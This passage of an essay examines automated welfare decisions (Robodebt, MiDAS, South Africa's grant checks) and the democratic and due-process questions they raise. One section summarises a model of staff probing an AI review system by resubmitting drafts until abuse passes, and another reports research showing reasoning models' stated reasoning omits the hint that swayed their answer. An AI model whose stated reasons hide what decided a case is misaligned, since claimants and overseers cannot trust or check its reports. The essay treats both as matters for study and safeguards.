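On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared both checks unconstitutional. The judgment, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), defines income as money received regularly from work, business or investments, which excludes one-off deposits. Judge Twala also struck down the rule that people could apply only online and the ban on new evidence in appeals. Under that ban, someone who failed a check because of money for a funeral could not submit the undertaker's receipt. The state conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

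The most quoted figure from the judgment, a fall in approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when stricter rules began in April 2022, is weaker evidence against the software than it seems. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the drop in recipients to the digital application process. But applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the share approved was about 69% both before and after. Everyone had to apply again, and only online, which probably kept more people from the grant that month than the checks did. The court also heard a better measure of the database errors, a South African research unit's 2021 estimate that the system was rejecting about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.

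The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 (Roberts, 2026). The court reserved judgment, and the Department of Social Development says it cannot finalise its plan for permanent income support until the court rules, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

### Bad policy or bad delegation?

Defenders of automation can reply that people caused these disasters. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the economist Nataliya Ilyushina said of Robodebt that "it is not the machine that failed" and blamed people for misjudging what the machine could do.

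The scheme's history gives her a good deal of support. In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might conflict with the law, and the department advised that Parliament would have to change the law. The proposal that ministers considered in March 2015 did not mention averaging or the legal risk, and claimed that no new legislation was necessary. The wider budget package was meant to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years, mostly through this measure. In 2015 the department also ran a version in which staff handled the cases, but they still averaged employers' figures when people didn't respond, which was just as wrong as when the process was automated.

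Money was also a factor in Michigan and South Africa. Michigan's agency owed the federal government 3.8 billion US dollars in 2010, a few years before it introduced MiDAS. South Africa's government brought in the bank check to stay within a budget for 10.5 million people, although it estimated that 18.3 million had incomes below the threshold. The National Treasury defended the check as the most reliable evidence of a person's means, and warned that ignoring loans and gifts could raise the cost by up to 60 billion rand a year. Judge Twala accepted that such a large grant needs safeguards against fraud, but concluded that these were meant to reduce the number of recipients.

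We can test the defenders' reply by imagining each policy without its software. Robodebt covered about 289,000 possible overpayments for each year of earnings, some fourteen times the number of files that officers used to review. Examining them properly would have required so many new staff that much of the saving would have disappeared. Holmes found that keeping staff out of the process was vital to the expected savings. Ministers could have adopted averaging without computers, but they would have had little reason to do it on this scale, so the bad policy depended on the delegation.

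In the Dutch case, the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families if officials had picked files at random, but people with two nationalities would not have been singled out. The law determined how severe the harm was, while the model influenced who suffered it. In Michigan, even a sound definition of fraud would have protected nobody, because no official applied it before the fines went out. The South African case is the hardest to classify. If the appeal court accepts the government's view that any deposit counts as income, the bank check will have applied the law correctly. The outdated databases would be wrong however the court rules.

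Robodebt also had technical faults. The system sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared, or counted an employer twice because it failed to match two versions of the employer's name. Better programmers could have fixed these faults, but the debts would still have been unlawful.

In all these cases, delegation made it easier for a mistake to survive. When one official misreads a rule, a colleague may decide a similar case differently, and the contrast gives somebody a reason to ask who is right. Software that makes the same mistake in every case produces no such contrast. Appeals do little to replace it. If a system makes 1,000 wrong decisions a week and 2% of the people affected appeal and win, the agency corrects 20 decisions and leaves 980 in place. It can then cite the low number of successful appeals as proof of accuracy. Australia's tribunal rejected income averaging in the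 cases it heard, but the software kept applying it to everyone else.

Few people appeal when the agency puts the burden of proof on them. Before Robodebt, an officer had to find evidence of a debt. Under the scheme, a recipient's failure to reply was enough to establish one, even if the letter had gone to an address she had left years earlier. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends a clear route to review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, published rules and algorithms, and a body with the power to audit such systems. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes. That seems right about Robodebt, where the department already had legal advice against the scheme and went ahead. An auditor's report would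 have helped only if somebody had the power to act on it over a minister's objection.

### From fixed rules to language models

iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". A language model is much less rigid. An AI agent could ask a South African applicant what the 700 rand was for and read her answer, which would remove the bank check's worst weakness. The exchange would not help her if the agency had told the agent to count every deposit, or to treat an unanswered message as an admission. Savings targets, a reversed burden of proof and a narrow appeal have the same effects with any software.

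But Robodebt's crudeness also made it possible to prove the error and undo it. Whiteford could see the flaw from a description of the method. Lawyers had to defeat averaging only once, and the government could then find every debt based on it and reduce those debts to zero. A language model might misread funeral payments only when the explanation is in a certain language or mentions a loan, and might get the next such case right. Officials looking for past victims would have to re-examine cases one by one. Publishing the business rules, as the commission recommends, would show what the agency had told the model to do, but not what the model did with a particular letter. The supplier might also have replaced the model before a court heard the first complaint.

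Robodebt's central error was stable, too. Averaging gave the woman with 13 fortnights of work the same false debt every time, so a monthly test that looked only for changes in the system's answers would have missed the error. Comparing those answers with the debts the law allowed could have exposed it before the department sent any letters.

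## Does delegation take power away from voters and their representatives?

In a parliamentary democracy, voters elect a parliament, which passes the benefits law and keeps a government in office. A minister runs the department, and its officials decide the claims. Accountability runs back along the same chain. The official explains a refusal to her manager, the minister answers questions in parliament, and voters can remove the government. Although nobody elected the official, this chain gives her the right to refuse somebody money.

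Software most visibly replaces the official who decides individual cases. But somebody also has to turn the statute into conditions, choose the data and decide how readily the system should flag a case, and those people may work for a supplier. The information that reaches managers and ministers can change too. An officer who sees thirty strange refusals in a week can tell her manager that something is wrong, while a program only records them. Ministers considering Australia's Robodebt scheme saw a proposal that didn't mention income averaging, the method the scheme used to calculate debts.

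Critics object that delegation can weaken democratic control even when most decisions are right. They argue that it shifts choices about values to the AI's designers, leaves the public unable to understand or resist decisions, and removes officials who might have refused an unlawful order.

### Software as an agent of government

Political scientists analyse such chains with principal-agent theory. A principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about it, and the principal can't watch everything the agent does. (The term "agent" predates AI agents and covers ministers, officials and contractors.) Parliament is the minister's principal, and the minister is the official's principal. Agents have interests of their own, so principals rely on reports, inspections, rewards and penalties.

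*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) applies this theory to AI. An AI system has no interests, but skewed data, errors in the model or a badly defined target can still make its outputs differ from what the principal wants. In the standard theory, the principal also dictates the terms, whereas a government that buys a standard product often has to accept the supplier's.

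Penalties can't deter software. Schmitz and Bryson point out in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) that officials care about their jobs and their liberty, while a developer can add or delete a program's response to a penalty at will. Any deterrent has to work on the people who build, buy and run the system.

Wuttke and colleagues identify three problems for a government that delegates to AI. It may be unable to judge how the system decides (assessability), people may be unable to challenge the result (contestability), and the government may be unable to take the task back (dependency). Dependency is easy to overlook because it develops slowly. Suppose a benefits office employs 400 claims officers and keeps 40 of them after automation. Five years later, the supplier doubles its price, or voters elect a party that promised to have people decide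 claims again. The office would have to recruit and train 360 officers while new claims kept arriving, and many of those who knew how to assess a claim from scratch would have left. The government could lawfully end the contract, but it couldn't then pay benefits on time.

Schmitz and Bryson add that a provider may go bankrupt or lose interest in the product, and that a system a government can't do without could be used to blackmail it. Wuttke and colleagues call the broader pattern "failure by success". Early gains encourage wider use, which erodes the government's own expertise, and by the time the loss of control becomes obvious, it is hard to reverse. They offer this as a prediction, since few governments have used AI widely enough for anyone to observe it.

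### How many honest people should an office investigate?

Some design choices look technical but are political. Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims a year, 2,000 of which are wrong. A model scores every claim, and investigators examine those that score above a threshold. The supplier offers two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 1,600 (80%) | 1,000 (50%) |
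| Wrong claims missed | 400 | 1,000 |
| Correct claims flagged | 4,900 (5%) | 980 (1%) |
| Share of flagged claims that are wrong | about 25% | about 51% |

Setting A catches 600 more wrong claims and puts 3,920 more honest people under investigation, between six and seven of them for each extra wrong claim. To choose, somebody has to decide how much the public gains from catching a wrong claim, $V$, and how much harm a needless investigation does, $h$. Setting A is better if

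$$600\,V>3{,}920\,h,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad h<0.153\,V.$$

If catching a wrong claim is worth 2,000 euros, setting A is better only when a needless investigation does less than about 306 euros of harm. That seems plausible if the investigation is a phone call. If the office stops payments for two months while it investigates, a family may lose its home, and setting A is very hard to defend.

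The same values determine the threshold for a single claim. If the model gives a probability $p$ that the claim is wrong, flagging it does more good than harm when

$$pV>(1-p)h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{h}{V+h}.$$

Much statistical software uses a threshold of 50% unless somebody changes it. That threshold is right only if $h$ equals $V$, so a programmer who keeps the default is treating a needless investigation as just as bad as a missed error, perhaps without noticing.

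The records of old claims contain no value for $h$. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that there is no established science for choosing what goal a system should optimise for. A party that campaigned against benefit fraud and a party that campaigned against harassing the poor could read the same table and choose different values of $h$ without either making a mathematical error. If $h$ is set in a supplier's configuration file, an election between those parties may not change it.

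Ministers could choose between the settings themselves if they saw the right figures. Accuracy alone could mislead them. Setting B sorts 98.02% of all claims correctly and setting A only 94.7%, but a program that flagged nobody would also be 98% accurate, because 98% of the claims are correct.

Under American administrative law, Congress may delegate power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it has to be especially explicit about questions of major importance. Caputo suggests a similar division of labour for setting the thresholds at which AI companies must test their products for danger. An AI system might do the technical work of proposing a threshold, while an accountable person accepts or rejects it. The idea suits benefits as well.

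Defenders of automation can answer that human officials have thresholds too. One officer investigates every claim with irregular earnings, while her colleague investigates hardly any. No parliament voted on how suspicious either should be, and no minister could find out how suspicious they are. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that computer systems take discretion away from such front-line officials. According to Schmitz and Bryson, that discretion tends to end up with a small number of system designers and data analysts. This may tighten democratic control, because a minister can't supervise how 400 officers use their judgment but can instruct five designers, and parliament can debate a written threshold.

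The American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr have long defended delegation on legal grounds. Their *Regulating by Robot* (2017) responded to growing alarm about machine learning in government, and its companion essay, *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* (2017), concludes that such uses fit well within existing legal frameworks. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) goes further, suggesting that algorithms might prove "more faithful agents of democratic institutions" than the present system. Unlike an official, who may quietly pursue her own goals, a model optimizes for the target it is given.

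This kind of faithfulness helps voters only if someone accountable to them set the target. A statute that lets a department automate its decisions makes the delegation lawful, but parliament can pass it without knowing that settings A and B exist. If a minister openly chooses between them, automation gives voters more control than they had over 400 separate officers. But if a supplier chooses, or nobody does, power moves from officials who at least worked for the government to people voters can't hold to account.

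### Following decisions from outside

*The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), by the legal philosopher Danaher, argues that public decisions may lose legitimacy when people can't understand them. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part. The term doesn't imply that computers have seized power, and he grants that such systems can have many good qualities. He focuses on opacity, the possibility that nobody can follow the reasoning, and sets aside the more familiar worry about governments gathering personal data in secret.

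Whether opacity matters depends on what makes a decision procedure legitimate. Some theorists judge legitimacy only by results, and others only by the procedure, for example by whether the people affected can understand it and contribute to it. Danaher thinks each view leads to odd conclusions on its own. Someone who cared only about results could approve of cruelty to a witness if it made the verdict more accurate, while a pure proceduralist could approve of a respectful process that clearly led to bad decisions. He counts both, so he sometimes has to trade one against the other.

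He then adapts an argument that the philosopher David Estlund made about rule by experts. The argument assumes that some public decisions are better than others by a standard independent of how they were made, and that a certain group recognises the better ones more reliably than everyone else. It seems to follow that decisions become more legitimate if that group makes them and other people lose their say. Danaher replaces the experts with algorithms. If results confer legitimacy, there is a case for letting the New York bail model, which chose better than the judges in simulations, decide who goes to jail, even if no defendant can understand how it decides. Danaher considers resisting such systems and accommodating them, but doubts that either will work without risking other things people value in public decisions.

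One answer is that government run by humans is already hard to follow. Caputo describes a recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air. The agency took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation. In the 1980s, while the Supreme Court was deliberating over an emissions case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo thinks AI could make such records easier to examine by translating technical material and pointing out the assumptions behind a conclusion.

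That could help a court a good deal with a rule on air pollution, where people wrote the reasoning down. It helps less when a model made the decision, because a second model may give a plausible explanation that doesn't match how the first one reached it. Most voters will never study a benefits system, whether people or a model make the decisions, so they depend on the few who do, such as journalists, opposition politicians and academics. Robodebt used a simple method that these people could examine, but a large model does not.

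People can't criticise a system unless they know it exists. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked the websites of 23 federal agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. It published the results in January 2026 in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Public information did not show whether 17 of the agencies (74%) used automation, and none had published guidelines or policies on it, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Ten of the 23 did not mention automated decisions under the scheme that requires agencies to publish information about their work, according to MLex's *43% of Australian government agencies don't mention automated decision-making* (2026).

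Some of the 17 may not use automation at all, even though they are permitted to. But an Australian could not find out from their websites whether they did, more than two years after a royal commission recommended publishing the rules and algorithms. From 10 December 2026, agencies and companies under Australia's Privacy Act must cover automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to the law firm MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* (2026). Voters who read "we use a computer program to assess claims" in a policy would learn that there is something to ask about, but not that the program investigates five honest people in every hundred.

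### Officials who can refuse

Political scientists use the term *representative bureaucracy* for a civil service whose members come from the same range of backgrounds as the public. Such officials are thought to bring knowledge and loyalties that no statute contains. For example, an official who has collected money for an aunt's funeral will recognise similar deposits in a South African applicant's account and can explain them to her colleagues.

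Schmitz and Bryson make a related argument about moral outlook, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka. Officials differ in what they notice and what they find unacceptable, so they correct one another, and someone can question an instruction or report it to the press. A more capable computer can't replace this protection, because it comes from having many people who differ. Offices that all use the same model share its blind spots, some of which may favour the company that sells it.

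Many democrats would see officials with strong convictions as a problem. The sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions", and an elected government is entitled to expect this for lawful policies. Officials who block a benefit reform because they dislike it also take power away from voters. The case for human officials is stronger when orders are unlawful, but even then their record is mixed. Robodebt went ahead despite warnings from government lawyers, and staff who handled cases themselves applied the same averaging. The American asylum figures show that an official's background can work against an applicant as easily as it can help the official understand them.

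Still, a government that wants to break the law on a large scale needs the cooperation of many officials, any one of whom could leak a document. If software does their work, the government may need only the few people who control the settings.

American officials are losing some of their independence for other reasons. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, and the executive has made some career officials easier to dismiss. Caputo reads the decision as an attempt to make responsibility clearer, because voters can more easily blame one president than dozens of agencies. But fewer people inside the government can then safely say no. Central control through software involves the same trade-off between clear responsibility and officials' freedom to refuse.

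Schmitz and Bryson don't conclude that governments should avoid AI. They propose three conditions. A clear line of human responsibility must run through every decision that involves an AI system and end with somebody who answers to elected representatives. Officials must be able to verify that the system works correctly. And a government should introduce AI only where this harms neither the faithful execution of the law nor the civil service's role as a source of long-term stability. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility vanishes because people mistakenly assign it to a machine, and they blame such arrangements on design choices. (Albania's Constitutional Court took a similar view of the virtual minister, Diella.)

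Their optimism about verification is more justified for some tasks than for others. In their example, a system highlights disputed points in two documents, and an official can check its work by reading both. The official can't check a 55% probability that a claimant misstated her income just by reading the claim. An investigation might show whether the claimant did so, but only the results of many investigations would show whether 55% was the right figure. The stability condition is also harder to apply than it sounds, because the harm may appear only under a later government that wants to misuse what it finds.

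### What a new government inherits

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that one government's safeguards can help a later one abuse the system. Language models give uncertain answers, so a careful government adds fixed criteria, thresholds and records until each proposed action either passes review or is flagged. This makes departures from the law easier to catch, but it also makes the boundary between what passes and what doesn't stable enough for people inside the government to learn.

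Peterson imagines a leader who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, the leader has to persuade many officers to read the rules selectively and write consistent justifications, and any of them may refuse or expose the plan. If a language model reviews the agency's actions instead, a few loyal staff can submit a draft, see what the model flags, change the wording and resubmit it.

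Peterson's model is purely mathematical, but part of it is easy to follow. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a single draft passes review and could do serious damage, and $\psi$ the probability that the measure then survives long enough to matter before a court or watchdog reverses it. The probability of at least one success in $M$ attempts is

$$1-(1-\rho\psi)^M.$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 4% and $\psi$ is 50%. The chance of at least one success is then 2% after one attempt, 18% after ten, and 87% after a hundred. Fixed criteria raise $\rho$, because what the staff learn from one flag still holds for the next draft. Wider use of AI review across government gives the staff more places to try. The safeguards that Peterson recommends follow from the same formula. Limits on how many versions political staff can submit reduce $M$, separating the people who review actions from those who carry them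 out reduces $\rho$, and quick remedies reduce $\psi$.

Making procedures more uniform therefore mainly exposes blatant abuse at first. Once good records exist, more uniformity exposes little else but makes the boundary easier to learn, and past some point it may do more harm than good. In Peterson's model, records that overseers can use always lower the risk, while uniform criteria always raise it. Governments tend to introduce both together. The model also predicts that a later democratic government will undo only part of an inherited system, because rebuilding all of it would cost more than the remaining risk seems to justify.

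These results follow from the assumption that uniform criteria are easier to exploit, not from observed cases. Peterson accepts that clearer rules may also shrink the grey area that an abuser needs, perhaps by enough to cancel the effect. Ministers' lawyers have always searched statutes for wording that a court would accept, but in Peterson's account AI adds a reviewer that works across many areas of government, answers instantly and never leaks. Researchers could test the theory after a change of government by checking whether more contested measures get through in agencies that rely heavily on such review.

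If Peterson is right, checking a system's consistency conflicts somewhat with protecting it from abuse. An auditor wants the same case to get the same answer in March and in September, and so does someone looking for wording that will pass. The sensible response is probably to let auditors run unlimited test cases but limit the attempts of the people the review is meant to restrain. Making the system unpredictable instead would be unfair to everyone else.

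### Public trust and the right to decide

Wuttke and colleagues also tested how people react to delegation. They recruited a British sample from an online panel, balanced by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198 people. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, one about tax, one about welfare benefits and one about bail. Each description was randomly shown in one of three versions. In the first, officials did the work as they do now. In the second, an AI system did it, with various benefits. The third added a paragraph to the second about one risk, which was that the government would come to depend on the system, that people couldn't fully contest its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "you can trust the government to make quick and good decisions".

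On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in government averaged 3.21 among people who read about officials and 3.71 among those who read about AI and its benefits. But the second group also felt a greater loss of control, by 0.36 points, although their text named no risks. When the text did name a risk, trust fell below 3.21, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to 5.43 for dependency and assessability and to 5.36 for contestability. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

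The researchers see this as support for their prediction of failure by success, assuming the public will learn about the risks as AI spreads. The experiment can't show that, because it only measured reactions within minutes. It also described the drawbacks of AI but not those of human officials. Reading about asylum officers in the same building who decide similar cases differently might have lowered trust in human government too. The finding that reading only about AI's benefits reduced people's sense of control is more telling, because nothing in that text prompted people to worry.

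Neither result shows whether delegation is legitimate. Danaher defines legitimacy as the property that a coercive procedure needs in order to exercise rightful authority over people. The experiment measured perceived legitimacy, which is what people believe and feel about a government. A paragraph about faster service raised trust by half a point without giving anyone a vote, a reason or an appeal, and a government could achieve the same with advertising. People might also distrust a lawful, well-supervised system because of a false story about it. Perceptions still matter in practice, because people who feel that they have lost control may stop cooperating or vote for whoever promises to give it back. Perceptions can also point to a real fault. But a good poll does not justify delegation, because people can trust a government that does not deserve it.

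### If the system never made a mistake

Supporters of AI often expect such objections to fade as the systems improve. Suppose a perfect system gives every claimant what the law requires. Nobody would have to choose between settings A and B, because the system would flag all 2,000 wrong claims and no correct ones.

Value choices remain wherever the law leaves discretion. If a statute allows an exception for hardship without defining hardship, there may be no correct answer, and calling the system "accurate" can only mean that its decisions match the judgment of whoever decided what counts as hardship. Parliament could define hardship precisely, which would return the choice to elected representatives but remove the flexibility that made the exception useful.

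Even if the system is perfect, Danaher's objection applies for anyone who thinks that people should be able to understand the decisions that govern them, though not for anyone who cares only about results. But people who care only about results would still need some way of knowing that the system was perfect, and they could not tell from outside whether an opaque system was always right or nearly always right.

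A government with a flawless system becomes more dependent on its supplier because it has even less reason to keep staff who can do the work. A later parliament that wants to decide differently will then need the supplier's help to carry out its own law.

How much is lost by replacing officials who can refuse orders depends on what the system applies accurately. If it applied the law perfectly and nobody could tamper with it, it would reject a minister's unlawful order more reliably than any civil servant. But it would also apply a cruel statute to everyone from the first day, without the delay and quiet leniency that officials sometimes use to soften such laws. In practice, somebody has to be able to change the system because parliaments change the law, and whoever holds that power could make it apply the minister's version of the law just as perfectly.

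## What is owed to the person the decision is about?

A government can keep firm democratic control of a system and still wrong a person the system decides about. In an invented case, a man lives on a disability benefit and has to confirm his circumstances every year. The benefit office writes to him and gives him four weeks to reply. Two days later an ambulance takes him to hospital, where he stays for six weeks. The law lets the office stop the benefit of anyone who fails to reply "without good reason". When he gets home, his payments have stopped.

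The state owes him three things. It should tell him the real reasons for the decision. It should consider the particulars of his case, which here means the weeks in hospital. It should also hear his side and let him appeal to someone who can restore the money.

These claims are older than computers, but software can defeat them in new ways. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American legal scholar Danielle Citron, describes one. American law protects people from unfair individual decisions through notice and a hearing, and from unfair general rules through publication and public comment. Programmers who translate a statute into code can accidentally change a rule. Neither protection then works, because nobody published the new rule and the notices don't mention it. In Colorado, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, which then made hundreds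 of thousands of wrong decisions.

### The real reasons

Without the real reasons, the man can't tell whether to send proof of his hospital stay, dispute a fact or accept the decision. Cofone argues that agencies and courts that use AI still have a duty to defend the reasoning behind their decisions, although AI sometimes makes this harder. An official who can say only that the system flagged the man has not fulfilled that duty.

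A rule-based system can meet this claim almost completely, because it can record the exact condition that stopped the payment, such as "no reply by day 28". Citron wanted such systems to keep an audit trail of the rules behind each decision. A claimant's lawyer could then compare those rules with the statute, and someone making that comparison might have caught Colorado's errors early.

A predictive model might instead estimate how likely it is that a claimant who hasn't replied has lost his entitlement, and the office might stop his payments if his score is above some threshold. If the formula is short, the office can tell him how much each fact added to his score. If the model is large, the office can change one fact at a time and report which changes would have kept him below the threshold. Either explanation would be true, but the legal test is whether he had a good reason not to reply,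 and the score doesn't measure that.

A language model's reasons look the best of all, because it can write a courteous letter that cites the right section and weighs the evidence. But if the model gives its decision first, it then writes reasons that fit that decision. Writing out the reasoning first, as many recent models do, seems safer, but something in the file can still affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

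In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured how often a model's account of its reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a complete account would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accounts mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The accounts that left out the hint were also longer on average than those that included it.

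Newer models have replaced both, and exam questions aren't benefit claims, so nobody should apply these percentages to a benefits office. But the experiment shows that a long, sensible explanation can omit the fact that decided the outcome. In the man's file, that fact might be an old note from a caseworker calling him difficult.

Officials make up reasons too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had influenced them when asked. An asylum officer who refuses a claim because he is tired, but cites inconsistent dates, may sincerely believe that the dates were his reason.

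Courts can't see what went on in an official's head, so they have long examined whether the stated reasons support the decision. That approach would also work for a language model, as long as the only question is whether the outcome is lawful. It works less well when the law allows either outcome, because good reasons are then available for both. A hidden cause, such as a person's foreign name, can determine the decision even though the reasons given in the letter support it.

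An official's reasons and a model's reasons can be checked in different ways. A court can question an official under oath, and she risks her job if she lies. With a model, an auditor can run the man's file a thousand times, with and without the caseworker's note, and count how often the answer changes. Nobody can do that with an official, because she remembers the first reading. A language model's reasons could therefore in principle be easier to check than a person's, but only if the agency has kept the version that decided the case and somebody runs the comparison. Without that comparison, the man has no way to find out whether the reasons in his letter are true.

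### The particulars of the case

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist who also writes on law and philosophy, calls the second claim *individual justice*. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), he defines it as the idea that each case needs to be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that individual justice requires human judgment because algorithms work by generalising.

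Rule-based software uses only the kinds of facts that somebody listed in advance. After complaints, the office could add a field for hospital stays, but the next person might have missed the deadline because a flood closed the post office, and the one after that because her son had died. A programmer can keep adding fields, but there will always be claimants whose reasons nobody anticipated.

A predictive model raises a different problem, because its estimates can be accurate for every group and still lead the office to stop the man's money wrongly. Suppose 1,000 people don't reply, of whom 940 have moved away or found work, and 60 are still entitled and had a good reason for not replying. If the model has only the lack of a reply to go on, it correctly gives each of them a 94% chance of having lost the entitlement. More data might put the man in a smaller group, perhaps people with frequent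 hospital visits, for whom the figure is 70%, but neither figure establishes whether he is still entitled.

A language model can read a letter from the ward even if nobody wrote a rule about hospitals. On Binns's definition, this may still fall short of individual justice because the model's response comes from patterns in what other people wrote. But the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that seemingly individual judgments also rest on generalisations. An official who accepts the letter, for example, assumes that letters from hospitals are usually genuine.

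Schauer seems right that nobody decides without generalising. The man has a more practical concern, which is whether the decision-maker can find out about an unexpected fact and act on it. A language model does this better than other software or an official who is only allowed to follow a checklist. But responding to such facts makes decisions less uniform. Binns recognises that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and the American asylum offices show how much officials' decisions differ when each judges every case afresh. The man has a right to a decision-maker that takes the hospital stay into account, though not to a lenient one.

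### A hearing and an appeal

The timing of a hearing can matter as much as its quality. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required New York to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments, because people with no other income might be unable to support themselves while waiting for an appeal. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court let the government stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government.

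This test can make hearings look wasteful. If a hearing costs 200 euros, and one in fifty prevents a mistake that would cost the claimant 3,000, each hearing prevents only 60 euros of harm on average. Citron observed that automation changes this calculation, because one hearing can expose a fault that affects many people. If each of those mistakes comes from faulty code that costs 499 other people the same amount, and the agency repairs the code and pays everyone back, the average benefit of a hearing rises to 30,000 euros. That benefit depends on the agency correcting the other cases too. Under Robodebt, the tribunal's rulings helped only the people who had appealed.

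A claimant can appeal against a rule-based decision fairly simply, by disputing either the fact or the rule. A score is much harder to dispute. The man can prove that he was in hospital, but he can't prove that 94% was wrong, since the figure could be right and he could still be one of the other six in a hundred. He has to argue that the office shouldn't have relied on the score at all.

An AI agent could call people in their own language before deciding their cases, and this would be cheap enough for an office to do for everyone. The same model should not also hear the appeal, because a second run is likely to miss whatever the first run missed.

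### The limits in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for cases where a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. Most public decisions would need the last of these, so the article in effect allows governments to delegate them if a legislature approves and attaches safeguards.

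The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap, because a company could calculate a score, a bank could refuse a loan because of it, and each could say that the other had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of that gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that welfare officials nearly always follow, although the judgment concerned private credit.

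A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the material to the authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. A language model's own account of its reasoning would probably fail this test unless someone had checked it, because the account may not describe the principles actually applied.

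Several countries go further in their own administrative law. Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the law leaves no discretion and no margin of assessment. This limit depends on the type of decision, however capable the software is. Unfortunately, a legislature that wants to automate a benefit can satisfy the rule by deleting the hardship exception that gave officials discretion.

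Finland also limits the type of software that may decide a case. Since May 2023, its authorities may automate a decision only if the matter doesn't call for case-by-case consideration and the system follows processing rules that a person wrote in advance. A predictive model or language model therefore could not decide a case, though it might still help an official. The person affected must generally be able to ask for a correction free of charge.

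France takes a third approach. In 2018 a group of senators challenged a law that let authorities decide individual cases by algorithm alone. They argued that officials would give up their power to assess individual situations, and that with self-learning algorithms an authority would not know which rules it had applied. The constitutional court upheld the law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (Conseil constitutionnel, 2018), partly because the law lets authorities apply only rules and criteria that they have set in advance.

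The court pointed to three conditions in the law. First, the decision must mention the algorithm, and the authority must explain its main features on request. If secrecy prevents that explanation, the authority can't rely on the algorithm alone. Second, the person must have an administrative appeal, which the authority also can't decide by algorithm alone. Third, the algorithm must not process sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

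The Conseil constitutionnel then added that the authority must control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore can't be the sole basis for a decision. A language model with fixed weights doesn't revise itself between claims, but if the supplier replaces it and the authority finds out only later, the authority has lost the control that the court required. Even if the model never changed, an authority would struggle to explain in detail how it handled a particular claim.

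### New Zealand and Australia widen delegation

The New Zealand government introduced the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill on 28 May 2026, the day of the budget, and Parliament passed it the next day with no select committee and no public submissions (Edlin, 2026). The bill became law when it received assent on 4 June (New Zealand Parliament, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, 2026).

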